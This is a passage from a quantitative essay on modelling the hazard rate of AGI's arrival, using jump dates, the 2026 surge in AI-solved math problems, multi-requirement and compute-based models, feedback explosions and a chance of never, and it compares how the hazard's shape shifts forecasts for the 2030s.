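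Averaging over several possible jump dates also helps, because the answer then doesn't depend on a single choice. But hindsight can still affect which dates are included. The example in an earlier section gave equal weight to no jump and to jumps in 2000, 2012 and 2020, which put the prior probability of a jump at 75%. If "no jump" gets half the weight and the three dates share the rest, the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 drops from 13% to 9%.

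A third remedy is to penalise models for extra regimes. The Akaike information criterion, which statisticians often use to choose between models, adds a two-point penalty for every number estimated. A constant hazard requires one estimate, while a hazard with one jump requires three because it has two rates and a date. With no arrivals, both models fit perfectly, so the constant hazard scores better by four points. The margin would be the same if the hazard had in fact risen tenfold in 2012, as long as AGI hadn't arrived. The penalty is a sensible guard against inventing regimes, but this result is no evidence that the hazard stayed constant.

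### A jump that can be measured

The situation is very different when many events could happen and some already have. Open problems in mathematics are a good example, because there are hundreds of well-known ones and each can be resolved separately.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page for the research group AI Impacts, estimated the hazard of a conjecture being resolved before the current wave of AI results. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. It then used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way of drawing a survival curve when some events haven't happened yet. At each age when a conjecture was resolved, the method takes the conjectures that had stayed open until then and multiplies the curve by the share that remained open. Unsolved conjectures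 therefore count for as long as they had been open.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. This half-life implies a constant hazard of 0.693/117, or 0.0059 a year, which is the 1 in 170 that Davidson used.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The most famous of the solved problems was the Riemann hypothesis. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on 20 November while working with the company's internal Claude models.

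If all hundred problems were open at the start of those six months, the hazard h satisfies exp(−0.5h) = 0.68, so h is 0.77 a year. The table compares this with the earlier rates.

| Problems | Period | Resolved | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | Up to 2020 | | 0.006 |
| The hundred most-discussed | 1992–2025 | At most 31 | At most about 0.01 |
| The hundred most-discussed | Best single year before 2026 | 4 | 0.04 |
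| The hundred most-discussed | Six months of 2026 | 32 | 0.77 |

The two long-run rates agree to within a factor of about two, although they come from different lists. The rate in 2026 was at least 70 times higher than either, and about 19 times higher than the highest rate in any earlier year.

Chance can't explain this. At the old rate of 1 in 170 a year, the expected number of resolutions among a hundred problems in six months is 0.3, and the probability of 32 or more is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. That figure assumes the problems are independent, which they aren't, because one new method can settle several of them. But even if the hundred problems were equivalent to only 25 independent ones, with eight resolved, the probability would still be less than one in a trillion.

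Choosing the date in hindsight hardly matters either. Someone picked the six-month window after noticing a wave of results, but there have been about 70 such windows since 1992, and multiplying one in a trillion by 70 still gives less than one in ten billion. The AGI record, by contrast, can't support even a change-point picked in advance.

### Checking what went into the count

The 1-in-170 baseline has known biases. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated hazard too high. Conjectures that went unsolved for a long time may also become more famous, which would make the estimate too low for conjectures in general. These biases could plausibly change the rate by a factor of a few, but not a hundred.

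That baseline also measures each conjecture's age from when it was posed. A jump in 2026 would come at different ages for different conjectures, so a survival curve by age would blur it. Counting resolutions by calendar date, as djbinder did, is the right way to look for a jump.

The estimate also depends on how many problems were still open. If the hundred problems were all open in 1992 and 31 of them had been resolved by the end of 2025, only 69 would have been left. Thirty-two resolutions would then imply a hazard of 1.25 a year instead of 0.77. If the ranking included papers from recent months, however, the estimate should be lower, because people write more about a problem once it is solved.

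The date a website marks a problem as solved may also differ from the date someone solved it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had settled some of them years earlier. A better search of old papers can therefore look like a jump in the hazard. This is much less likely for the hundred most-discussed problems in mathematics, because their solutions would rarely go unnoticed.

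Companies also choose which problems to try and which results to announce, so a list of successes is no use without the failures. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, too few to change these figures much.

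These rates depend heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, compared with 9% for the 4,000, counting partial results. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the company had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried in the work behind another result.

But to convert a success rate per problem into a hazard, we need to know how long the attempts took. If the 4,000 attempts had taken a year, a 6% success rate would mean a hazard of 0.06 a year, ten times the old rate. If they took a month, the hazard was about 120 times the old rate.

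The model's successes were not limited to obscure problems, since 90 of its 372 results were from a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by language models. That list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), has dated editions and keeps the original ranks of problems that have since been resolved, so anyone can fix the set of problems before counting how many have been solved. However, only 148 of the 500 entries in the October edition had separately dated notes on their status, so some problems on the list may not have been open.

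Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a smaller list of open problems whose solutions a computer program can check. When the comment on Understanding AI appeared, AI had solved three of the 50. A fixed list with automatic checking removes most arguments about what counts as a solution, but it favours problems that ask for a specific object, such as a curve or a matrix with certain properties. In September 2026, Epoch AI changed its rule for counting joint solutions by people and AI, so a count that includes solutions from before and after that date could rise solely because of the new rule.

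Even in mathematics, "resolution" needs a careful definition, because a count of resolved problems leaves out partial progress. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues describe it as the first result to exclude a whole strip of possible zeros, but it did not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros on the line at 1/2. A hazard model of the hypothesis would have recorded no event in October and one in November. At the time of the October edition, ProofAtlas listed 243 of its 500 problems as open with some special cases solved.

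### More attempts, and easier problems first

Part of the jump probably came from a large increase in attempts. A problem's yearly hazard is roughly the number of serious attempts on it each year multiplied by each attempt's chance of success. Most open problems get few serious attempts, because mathematicians are scarce. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time each, and very roughly cost $100 to $1,000 each. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for $400,000 to $4 million.

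This is the same as the distinction between the hazard per year and the hazard per unit of compute. The count of resolutions shows that the yearly hazard rose, but not how much of the rise came from better attempts and how much from more attempts.

It also doesn't show that the hazard will stay at 0.77. If it did, and applied equally to the 68 remaining problems, about 37 of them would be solved within the next year. But the first 32 may have been the ones within reach of current AI, in which case progress on the rest would be much slower until the models improved. In Downey's tumour example, the patients who remain are likewise the low-risk ones.

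Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how hard it can be to tell such explanations apart. Zhao studies a different hazard, the chance that an AI agent fails at each point in a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, plots how often agents complete tasks against how long the tasks take people. Several analysts had fitted survival curves to these data and concluded that this hazard falls as the agent gets further into a task.

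Zhao proves that the curves can't support that conclusion, because with one outcome per task, a changing hazard looks the same as a mixture of different tasks. The curve could have the same shape if every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, or if the hazard rose during each task.

Under certain assumptions, repeated runs can separate differences between tasks from a hazard that changes during a task. If an agent attempts the same task twice and the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed depends on how much of the variation lies between tasks. At one extreme, every task is either always solved or never solved, and two runs both succeed as often as one does. At the other, all tasks of the same length are equally hard, and the chance of two successes is the square of the chance of one. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and, in one release, found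 evidence for five frontier models against a hazard that stays level or falls on average. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

If each mathematics problem had a constant hazard, a mixture of easy and hard problems would make the overall hazard fall over time, because the easy ones would be solved first. Such a mixture could not make it rise, so it can't explain the hundredfold increase in 2026. If the list of problems is fixed and the solutions are correctly dated, the hazards of individual problems must have gone up.

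Neither kind of help is available for AGI, because its arrival is a single event instead of a hundred, and nobody can rerun the history of AI research.

### From mathematics to AGI

The mathematical case shows that the hazard of a difficult intellectual achievement can rise about a hundredfold within a year or so. In mid-2025, djbinder recalls, the big news was that AI systems had won gold at an olympiad for high-school students. A forecaster who fitted a constant hazard to centuries of conjectures would have been confident and badly wrong about 2026. One who allowed a 1% chance each year of a hundredfold jump would have given the 2026 result a probability of around 1 in 1,000, which is still a poor forecast but more than 45 orders of magnitude higher than the constant-hazard forecaster's probability.

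This is a good reason to include possible jumps in a model of AGI, including future ones, and it weakens the case for treating a constant hazard as the safe default. But it is only one example, and it was noticed because the jump was so large. Many other hazards have presumably stayed flat, so we can learn little from it about how often jumps occur.

Raising AGI's first-trial probability from 1/170 to about 0.77 would be a mistake. Davidson used old conjectures to estimate how long people take to solve hard problems they have just started on, whereas the 2026 rate measures how quickly AI solves problems after seventy years of AI research. The jump also doesn't make proving theorems any more like building AGI than it seemed in 2021.

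Unlike many other tasks, mathematical problems have exact statements and answers that a computer can often check. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Making thousands of attempts is practical when checking can pick out the successes. A computer can't check in the same way whether someone has managed a team well or chosen the right research question.

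The results may also do little to speed up AI research in the near term. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, but thinks that dwelling on this misunderstands mathematics, since new ideas eventually find uses once people understand them. Waiting for those uses is still a slower route to AGI than having AI design better training methods.

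The largest obstacle to the inference is that AGI requires success at virtually every cognitive task, while a count of solved problems rises with each success. Suppose there were a thousand separate tasks, and the hazard of AI learning to do each one as well and as cheaply as a person were 0.77 a year. AI would learn half of the tasks within eleven months and 99% in about six years, but the median wait for all thousand would be more than nine years. If a few tasks had a hazard of only 0.05, the date would depend almost entirely on those few, and a jump in the hazard of the other tasks would barely change it.

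## What if the hazard changes gradually, or AGI never comes?

If AGI requires success at many separate tasks, its hazard could rise for decades without any change-point. AI would be very unlikely to master all the tasks in the first few years, but its chance of mastering the last one would grow as it mastered the others. The hazard would also change gradually if there were a limit to how hard AGI could be, or if AI sped up its own development. If there were some chance that AGI is impossible, the hazard would eventually fall towards zero.

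### Many requirements

Davidson built a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting. Each has its own first-trial probability and its own run of failures since 1956. If there are k achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/N and one virtual success, the chance of having all of them within n years is

[n/(N − 1 + n)]ᵏ

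To isolate the effect of the curve's shape, Davidson adjusted N to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25% for any number of requirements. A single requirement then has the familiar first-trial probability of 1/300. With two requirements, each has a probability of about 1/100, and with a hundred, about 42%. The table shows the chance of AGI in the year after each date if it has not arrived by then.

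| No AGI by the end of | 1 requirement | 2 requirements | 100 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.32% | 0.16% | under 0.001% |
| 1985 | 0.30% | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| 2026 | 0.27% | 0.34% | 0.45% |
| 2055 | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.46% |
| 2155 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.34% |

The hazard peaks in the 2020s with two requirements and in the 2040s with a hundred. It then falls slowly, because a very long run of failures suggests that at least one requirement is extremely hard.

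This shape fixes a fault in Davidson's basic rule, which makes 1956 the most likely year for AGI. It also raises the near-term forecast. As of the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one requirement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises because a hundred requirements cut the chance of AGI in the first 30 years from 9% to 1%, and since the 100-year total is fixed, the lost probability moves to later years.

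Davidson also simulated a sequential version, in which the steps must happen in order, at most one per year. This keeps the early hazard low for longer and raises the later hazard by more. With ten steps, the hazard overtakes that of the basic rule after about 50 years, and from then on the two differ by at most a factor of about two.

These results depend on not knowing how many requirements AI has already met. In the version with two requirements, if one was still unmet at the end of 2020, the chance of meeting it by the end of 2036 was 16/180, or 9%. If both were unmet, the chance of meeting both was the square of that, or 0.8%. Davidson's 5.4% is an average of these cases. Someone who thinks several independent breakthroughs are still missing should forecast much less than 5.4%.

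The choice to fix the 100-year probability matters too. Davidson notes that one could instead assume a first-trial probability of 1/1000, fix the probability over 500 years and assume a hundred requirements. AGI within the first century would then be almost impossible. Davidson considers it unreasonable to be confident in that view but gives it some weight.

### Ten steps by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used required steps to reach a far lower forecast. They were entering an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, given that the earlier ones succeed:

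| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in the production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
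| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It differs from other forecasts partly because the definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, at scale. Davidson's definition of AGI doesn't require robots, and removing that step raises the product to 0.7%. Also assuming that nothing could derail progress would raise it to 1.8%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low number. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%, and raising it to 79% would increase the result from 0.4% to 10%. Few people can judge such events accurately enough to rule out an error of that size, especially if the errors are all in the same direction.

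They name two mistakes that would make the method unfair. One is to overlook other routes to the same end. They think their steps are generic enough to avoid this, but that is doubtful for the second step, because an AI that learned a job as slowly as a person could still be copied many times. Their best reply is that some skills take people decades to learn, and the 2043 deadline was only twenty years away.

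The other mistake is to estimate the probability of a step without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted for this. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, and would also be more likely to go to war.

The 16% for running costs is the lowest number in the table. It, and therefore the whole forecast, depends heavily on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which is disputed in neuroscience. They put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and guessed that AGI would probably need to be within a factor of 10,000 of it. They thought hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. Davidson's figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is at least 100,000 times lower and would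 be enough to close that gap in cost-efficiency.

The steps that involve cost and production have gone well since 2023. Stewart finds that AI prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology, which is relevant to the third step. At Emberson's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, computing capacity would have grown more than sixtyfold since the essay appeared. But nobody has yet met the third step's target for AI that can do nearly all valuable work, and growth in capacity may slow.

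No derailment has stopped progress so far, although Anthropic and OpenAI paused training for a time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments until 2043. If that risk were spread evenly over the period, reaching the end of 2026 without one would raise the chance to 45%. But they expected regulation and war to become more likely as AGI approached, so the early years probably carried less than an even share of the risk.

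Davidson's model disagrees so much with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's mainly because the two use the steps to AGI differently. Davidson estimated the overall difficulty of AGI from the record of past technologies and used the steps only to shape the curve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated the overall difficulty from the steps themselves, by multiplying ten guesses. The past technologies presumably needed many steps too, yet the successful ones took a median of 75 years. Before trusting a product of ten guesses, a forecaster should check what the same method would have predicted for those successful technologies.

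### A limit on how hard AGI can be

Suppose a lost key is equally likely to be in any of 20 drawers. The chance of finding it in the first drawer is 1/20, but after ten empty drawers the chance for the next one is 1/10. Each empty drawer raises the hazard because fewer drawers remain.

Davidson's log-uniform model treats compute in the same way. The range between the two-week and evolutionary figures, 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, contains 20 equally likely tenfold increases. Davidson reserved 20% for the possibility that AGI needs even more compute, which leaves 4% for each tenfold increase. After u of them without AGI, the remaining probability is 1 − 0.04u, so the hazard per tenfold increase is

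0.04/(1 − 0.04u) = 1/(25 − u)

By 2020, GPT-3 had used up about 2.5 of the 20. In Davidson's $100 million case, the largest training run would grow by another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036, so the chance of AGI was 3.3/22.5, or 15%. In the $100 billion case, it would grow by 6.3 factors of ten, which gives 28% (Davidson reports 29%).

GPT-6 Astra has since brought the total to about six. The hazard per tenfold increase has therefore risen from 4.4% to 5.3%, and it would reach 20% just before 10⁴¹ operations. If growth in compute slows after 2030 as assumed earlier, the model now gives a 16% to 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, versus 6% or 7% for the version that compares compute with research.

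Davidson's usual rule can't represent a limit of this kind because its distribution has a long tail. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ operations and 90% sure that it needs less than 10⁴⁰. If the rule uses one virtual success and counts each tenfold increase as a trial, it must put more than half of the probability below 10²³. Spreading the 90% evenly over the powers of ten in that range would put the median at about 10³¹.

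The log-uniform model's weakness is that its hazard depends on where the range ends. Moving the upper limit from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁵, while still reserving a 20% probability for higher amounts, would raise the current hazard from 5.3% to 8.7% per tenfold increase. Davidson warns that an arbitrary end-point makes the hazard arbitrary, and that the hazard in such a model drops suddenly once the end-point has passed. The evolutionary figure does provide a reason for choosing 10⁴¹, though a speculative one.

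A lower limit can be gradual too. Betancourt (2022), in *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior*, describes events that hardly ever happen until enough of some input has built up. The example is grapevines, which need a certain amount of accumulated warmth before they enter their next stage of growth. In the simplest version, the event is impossible below the threshold, and the ordinary hazard applies above it. Betancourt also gives a smooth version, in which the hazard rises gradually and reaches half its full strength at the threshold. For AGI, the input could be compute, but the forecaster would have to guess the threshold because there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to estimate it.

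### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback could make the hazard rise much faster. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models AI capability, A, as growing through separate improvements. Until the next improvement arrives, its hazard is constant at κA^ε, where κ and ε are constants. When it arrives, it multiplies A by 1 + h, which changes the hazard of the improvement after it.

The sign of ε determines whether there is eventually an explosion, meaning infinitely many improvements in a finite time. Randomness affects only the date. If the gains from extra research effort outweigh the tendency for ideas to get harder to find, ε is positive, and the waits between improvements shrink quickly enough for an explosion to happen. If ε is zero or negative, there is never an explosion.

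The calculations use ε = 0.39, from a 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. Suppose each improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. Each later doubling then takes 0.763 times as long as the one before, so the mean time to the explosion is

4.5 × (1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months

The model measures time from the point when AI does all AI research, and nobody knows when that will be. AGI might arrive well before the explosion. The model's numbers are meant as illustrations rather than forecasts, and a result of infinite capability is a sign that the model has broken down.

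The spread of possible dates depends on the size of the improvements. All times in the table are in months.

| Gain from each improvement | Mean time to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Mean time left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
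| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

For someone who can't see the improvements, the hazard of an explosion starts at zero, rises, and levels off at the hazard of the first improvement, which is 0.22 a month with doublings. It levels off there because a very late explosion most likely means the first improvement was slow to arrive. Someone who does see the improvements would move the expected date earlier after each one and later during each wait.

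The fourth column comes from a test of whether improvements arrive at a constant rate or at a rate that grows by a known percentage with each one. The observer records the waits between improvements and decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error under either hypothesis. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate by ℓ, the observer needs roughly 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) improvements when ℓ is small. This is because the log-rate has risen by nℓ after n improvements, and the evidence from each wait grows with the square of that rise, so the total evidence grows as ℓ²n³.

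This test is as favourable to the observer as possible, because it assumes that the observer knows the original rate, the size of the acceleration and the date it began. If the original rate were unknown, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though nobody has proved this. The result doesn't cover acceleration that begins at an unknown date, which is the usual change-point problem. Even so, it suggests that observers would get months of warning from small, frequent improvements but almost none from a few large ones.

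Uncertainty about ε makes a long wait much more likely. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* gives an example in which ε has a 74% chance of being positive. If it is positive and improvements are small, there is a 15% chance that the explosion takes more than five years. Five years without an explosion should therefore raise the probability that one will never happen from 26% to 70%.

If every improvement takes a fixed time to put into use, however short, capability never becomes infinite in the model. It still grows extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months.

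### Acceleration in economic history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar feedback model to estimates of the world's total output since 10,000 BCE. In this model the growth rate of output, y, is roughly

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

where s, B and δ are constants. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving δ aside, each doubling of the economy makes it grow 46% faster. A positive B leads to infinite output at a finite date, and the median date was 2047. Other choices of data gave medians from 2041 to 2060. The chance of no explosion at all was practically zero.

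Roodman read the result of infinite output as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse. He did not take infinite output literally, because economies run on finite energy and people would change how much they consume and invest.

The model fits recent history badly, with output falling further and further behind its predictions since 1960. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median explosion date was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047. A similar forecast from 1960, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, has already failed. It extrapolated world population to infinity on 13 November 2026.

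Roodman also discusses a model by the economist Robin Hanson that describes this history as a sum of exponential trends, each faster than the last. The growth rate stays nearly constant for a long time, then shifts when a faster trend overtakes the others, as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The next trend in Hanson's model would double output within days. The same few thousand years of rough data can therefore suggest either smooth acceleration or a series of jumps.

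### A chance of never

All the simple rules so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually if research continues. Betancourt shows why this is an assumption: an event is certain to happen only if its cumulative hazard grows without limit. If there is a probability c that AGI never comes, the survival function is

S(t) = c + (1 − c)S₀(t)

where S₀ is the survival function if AGI is possible. Medical statisticians call c the cure fraction, after patients whose disease will never return. The cumulative hazard can then never exceed −log c, which is 1.61 for a 20% chance of never.

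If AGI might be impossible, the predictive hazard falls towards zero as years pass without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise it has a constant hazard of 5% a year from the start of 2027. The predictive hazard starts at 4%, falls to 3% after twenty years without AGI, and reaches 0.45% if AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2100. By then, its absence would have raised the chance that it is impossible to 91%.

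Davidson's rule responds to failure much more slowly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 23% after the failures up to 2020, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. Even a thousand years without AGI would raise the 20% only to 52%, because the rule already allows for AGI being possible but very hard.

Higher first-trial probabilities lead to larger updates. At 1/10, the failures up to 2020 raise the chance of "impossible" from 20% to 67%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/50. Davidson thought it implausible that 64 years of failure could be such strong evidence about whether AGI is possible, and took this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

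The underlying problem predates AI. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2024), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the claim that a pattern will hold forever, however often it has held so far. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that gives such claims a positive probability.

One way to get this result for AGI is to put half of the initial probability on "never" and apply Laplace's rule to the rest. After n failures, the chance of "never" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99% after 71 years. If the other half follows Davidson's 1/300 rule instead, the chance after 71 years is only 55%. Most of the apparent evidence that AGI is impossible therefore comes from Laplace's rule, which assigns an unreasonably high probability to AGI arriving almost at once.

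A permanent ban or a catastrophe that ended research could also prevent AGI, but both belong in the model as competing risks. AGI's absence so far is evidence that AGI may be impossible, but it is only weak evidence about whether governments will ban it.

### When flat steps are good enough

A piecewise-constant hazard can give the same chance of no AGI as any of these curves at every change-point. This happens when each step equals the curve's average over that period, because the cumulative hazards are then equal at the end of the period. The chances can differ only within a period. For example, if the true hazard rises in a straight line from 1% to 3% a year over ten years, a constant 2% hazard gives a chance of no AGI that is never off by more than 2.5 percentage points.

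Flat steps therefore suit the model with a hundred requirements. Its hazard averages 0.04% a year up to 1985, 0.35% from then until 2026, and 0.46% from 2027 to 2055. If forecasters could tell when AI met each requirement, the hazard would actually jump once only one was left, so steps would be more than an approximation.

Two steps are also enough for the log-uniform model over the next decade. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030 and by 50% a year afterwards, the hazard is about 4% a year at first and 1.1% a year later. The slowdown in compute growth affects the hazard far more than the gradual rise in hazard per tenfold increase in compute. Near the model's upper limit, the steps would have to be much shorter.

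With feedback, the answer depends on how precise the forecast needs to be. In the example with doublings, a flat hazard with the same 19-month mean would put 47% of the probability in the first year, instead of the correct 14%. For a forecast by decade, this error hardly matters, and a single jump in the hazard when AI takes over AI research would be enough, provided that ε is positive.

Davidson argued that a different curve would change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two if the assumptions about AGI's initial difficulty, the effect of failures and the growth of inputs stayed the same. The only exception Davidson could think of was a model in which AGI was unusually likely or unlikely to arrive in 2020–2036, which nobody in 1956 would have had grounds to assume. A model in which the hazard jumped recently makes that kind of assumption, so it needs support from evidence that emerged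 after 1956.

A flat final step causes the largest errors when AGI might never come. In the example with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, a constant hazard of 3.7% a year gives the same chance of AGI by the end of 2039 as the original model. But it leaves only a 6% chance of no AGI by 2100, compared with 22% in the original model. A forecaster can avoid this error by lowering the hazard in later steps or by keeping "never" as a separate hypothesis.

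## How far does the hazard's shape move probability between the 2030s and 2100?

A forecaster can usually replace a curved hazard with flat steps without changing the forecast much, but the overall shape matters more. Compared with a hazard of AGI that stays level, one that drops sharply after 2032 can halve the chance of AGI in the 2030s or raise it by almost a third, depending on what the two forecasts have in common.

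Three invented forecasts, which nobody has published, show how this happens. Each starts at the beginning of 2027 with no AGI.

- The constant hazard stays the same forever.
- The falling hazard is 1/(b + t), where t is the number of years since the start of 2027. This is what Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives after b years without AGI.
- The surge is a high, flat hazard for six years, to the end of 2032, and a fifth of that rate afterwards, because growth in compute and the research workforce has slowed.

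### The same hazard today

Suppose first that all three forecasters put today's hazard at 5% a year. For the falling hazard this means b = 20, as if the clock had started in 2007.

The surge then has a hazard of 5% for six years and 1% after that. Its cumulative hazard is

- 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 by the end of 2029
- 6 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.01 = 0.37 by the end of 2039
- 6 × 0.05 + 68 × 0.01 = 0.98 by the end of 2100

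The chances of no AGI by those dates are e^(−0.15) = 86%, e^(−0.37) = 69% and e^(−0.98) = 38%. Subtracting each from the one before gives the chance of AGI in each period.

| Hazard | AGI in 2027–2029 | AGI in the 2030s | AGI in 2040–2100 | No AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 14% | 34% | 50% | 2% |
| Falling | 13% | 26% | 39% | 21% |
| Surge | 14% | 17% | 32% | 38% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

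The forecasts barely differ before 2030, because the surge model's hazard falls little in three years. Transformative AI is half as likely to arrive in the 2030s under the surge model as under a constant hazard, and about fifteen times as likely to arrive after 2100.

The name "surge" is slightly misleading, because this forecast's hazard is never above the constant one. It matches the constant hazard before 2033 and is four-fifths lower from then on. The chance of AGI before 2040 is 48% with the constant hazard, 39% with the falling one and 31% with the surge.

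### The same total by 2100

Now suppose that the three forecasters agree on an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2100 and choose today's hazard to fit.

Let the surge's initial rate be λ. Its cumulative hazard by the end of 2100 is

6λ + 68 × λ/5 = 19.6λ

A 20% chance of no AGI by the end of 2100 requires a cumulative hazard of −log 0.2 = 1.609. The hazard is therefore λ = 8.2% a year from 2027 through 2032 and λ/5 = 1.6% a year from 2033. By the end of 2029 the cumulative hazard is 3λ = 0.246, which gives a 78% chance of no AGI. By the end of 2039 it is 6λ + 7 × λ/5 = 0.608, which gives 54%.

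| Hazard | Rate at the start of 2027 | AGI in 2027–2029 | AGI in the 2030s | AGI in 2040–2100 | AGI before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.2% | 6% | 18% | 55% | 25% |
| Falling | 5.4% | 14% | 27% | 39% | 41% |
| Surge | 8.2% | 22% | 24% | 34% | 46% |

The surge gave the lowest chance of AGI before 2040 when the forecasters agreed on today's hazard, but it gives the highest when they agree on the total probability by 2100. In both cases its hazard drops to a fifth after six years. To reach 80% by 2100 with such a low hazard after 2032, the hazard before then has to be very high.

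The falling hazard hardly changes between the two tables. With b = 20 it already gave a 79% chance by 2100, so b only has to shrink to 18.5.

A claim about shape alone, such as "the hazard will drop after 2032", therefore has no definite implication for the 2030s. A well-known example is the claim in a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) post that AGI is "either this decade or bust". In the post, "bust" means a lower probability per year after 2030, once training compute can no longer grow so fast. On its own, the slogan is compatible with a 14% chance of AGI before 2030, the same as under one constant hazard, or with 22%, more than three times the chance under another. The post also gives dates, which removes the ambiguity, including even odds by 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does.

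### Which number to keep fixed

The choice should depend on why the forecaster expects the hazard to drop. Evidence that chip factories can't expand fast enough in the 2030s is a reason to lower the hazard from then on, but not to think AGI more likely in 2027. Today's hazard should therefore stay the same, and the total probability should fall.

Suppose bad news about chip factories convinces someone with a constant hazard of 2.2% a year that the rate will drop to a fifth of that after 2032. Their chance of AGI by 2100 should fall from 80% to 35%, and their chance before 2040 from 25% to 15%. To keep the 80%, they would have to raise today's hazard almost fourfold, which the news would not justify.

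Keeping the total probability fixed makes more sense for someone who has separate grounds for that total and is only asking about timing. They might think that AGI needs an uncertain amount of further progress, and that enough of it will very probably happen this century. 80,000 Hours reasons this way when it argues that powerful AI is most likely to appear while the compute and labour going into AI are growing fastest. Even then, slower growth after 2032 might reduce the progress made this century, in which case the total probability should come down a bit.

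Many people think about forecasts in terms of the median, the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving. The comparison changes again if the three forecasters share a median at the end of 2039.

| Hazard | Rate at the start of 2027 | AGI in 2027–2029 | AGI in the 2030s | AGI in 2040–2100 | No AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.3% | 15% | 35% | 48% | 2% |
| Falling | 7.7% | 19% | 31% | 35% | 15% |
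| Surge | 9.4% | 24% | 26% | 34% | 16% |

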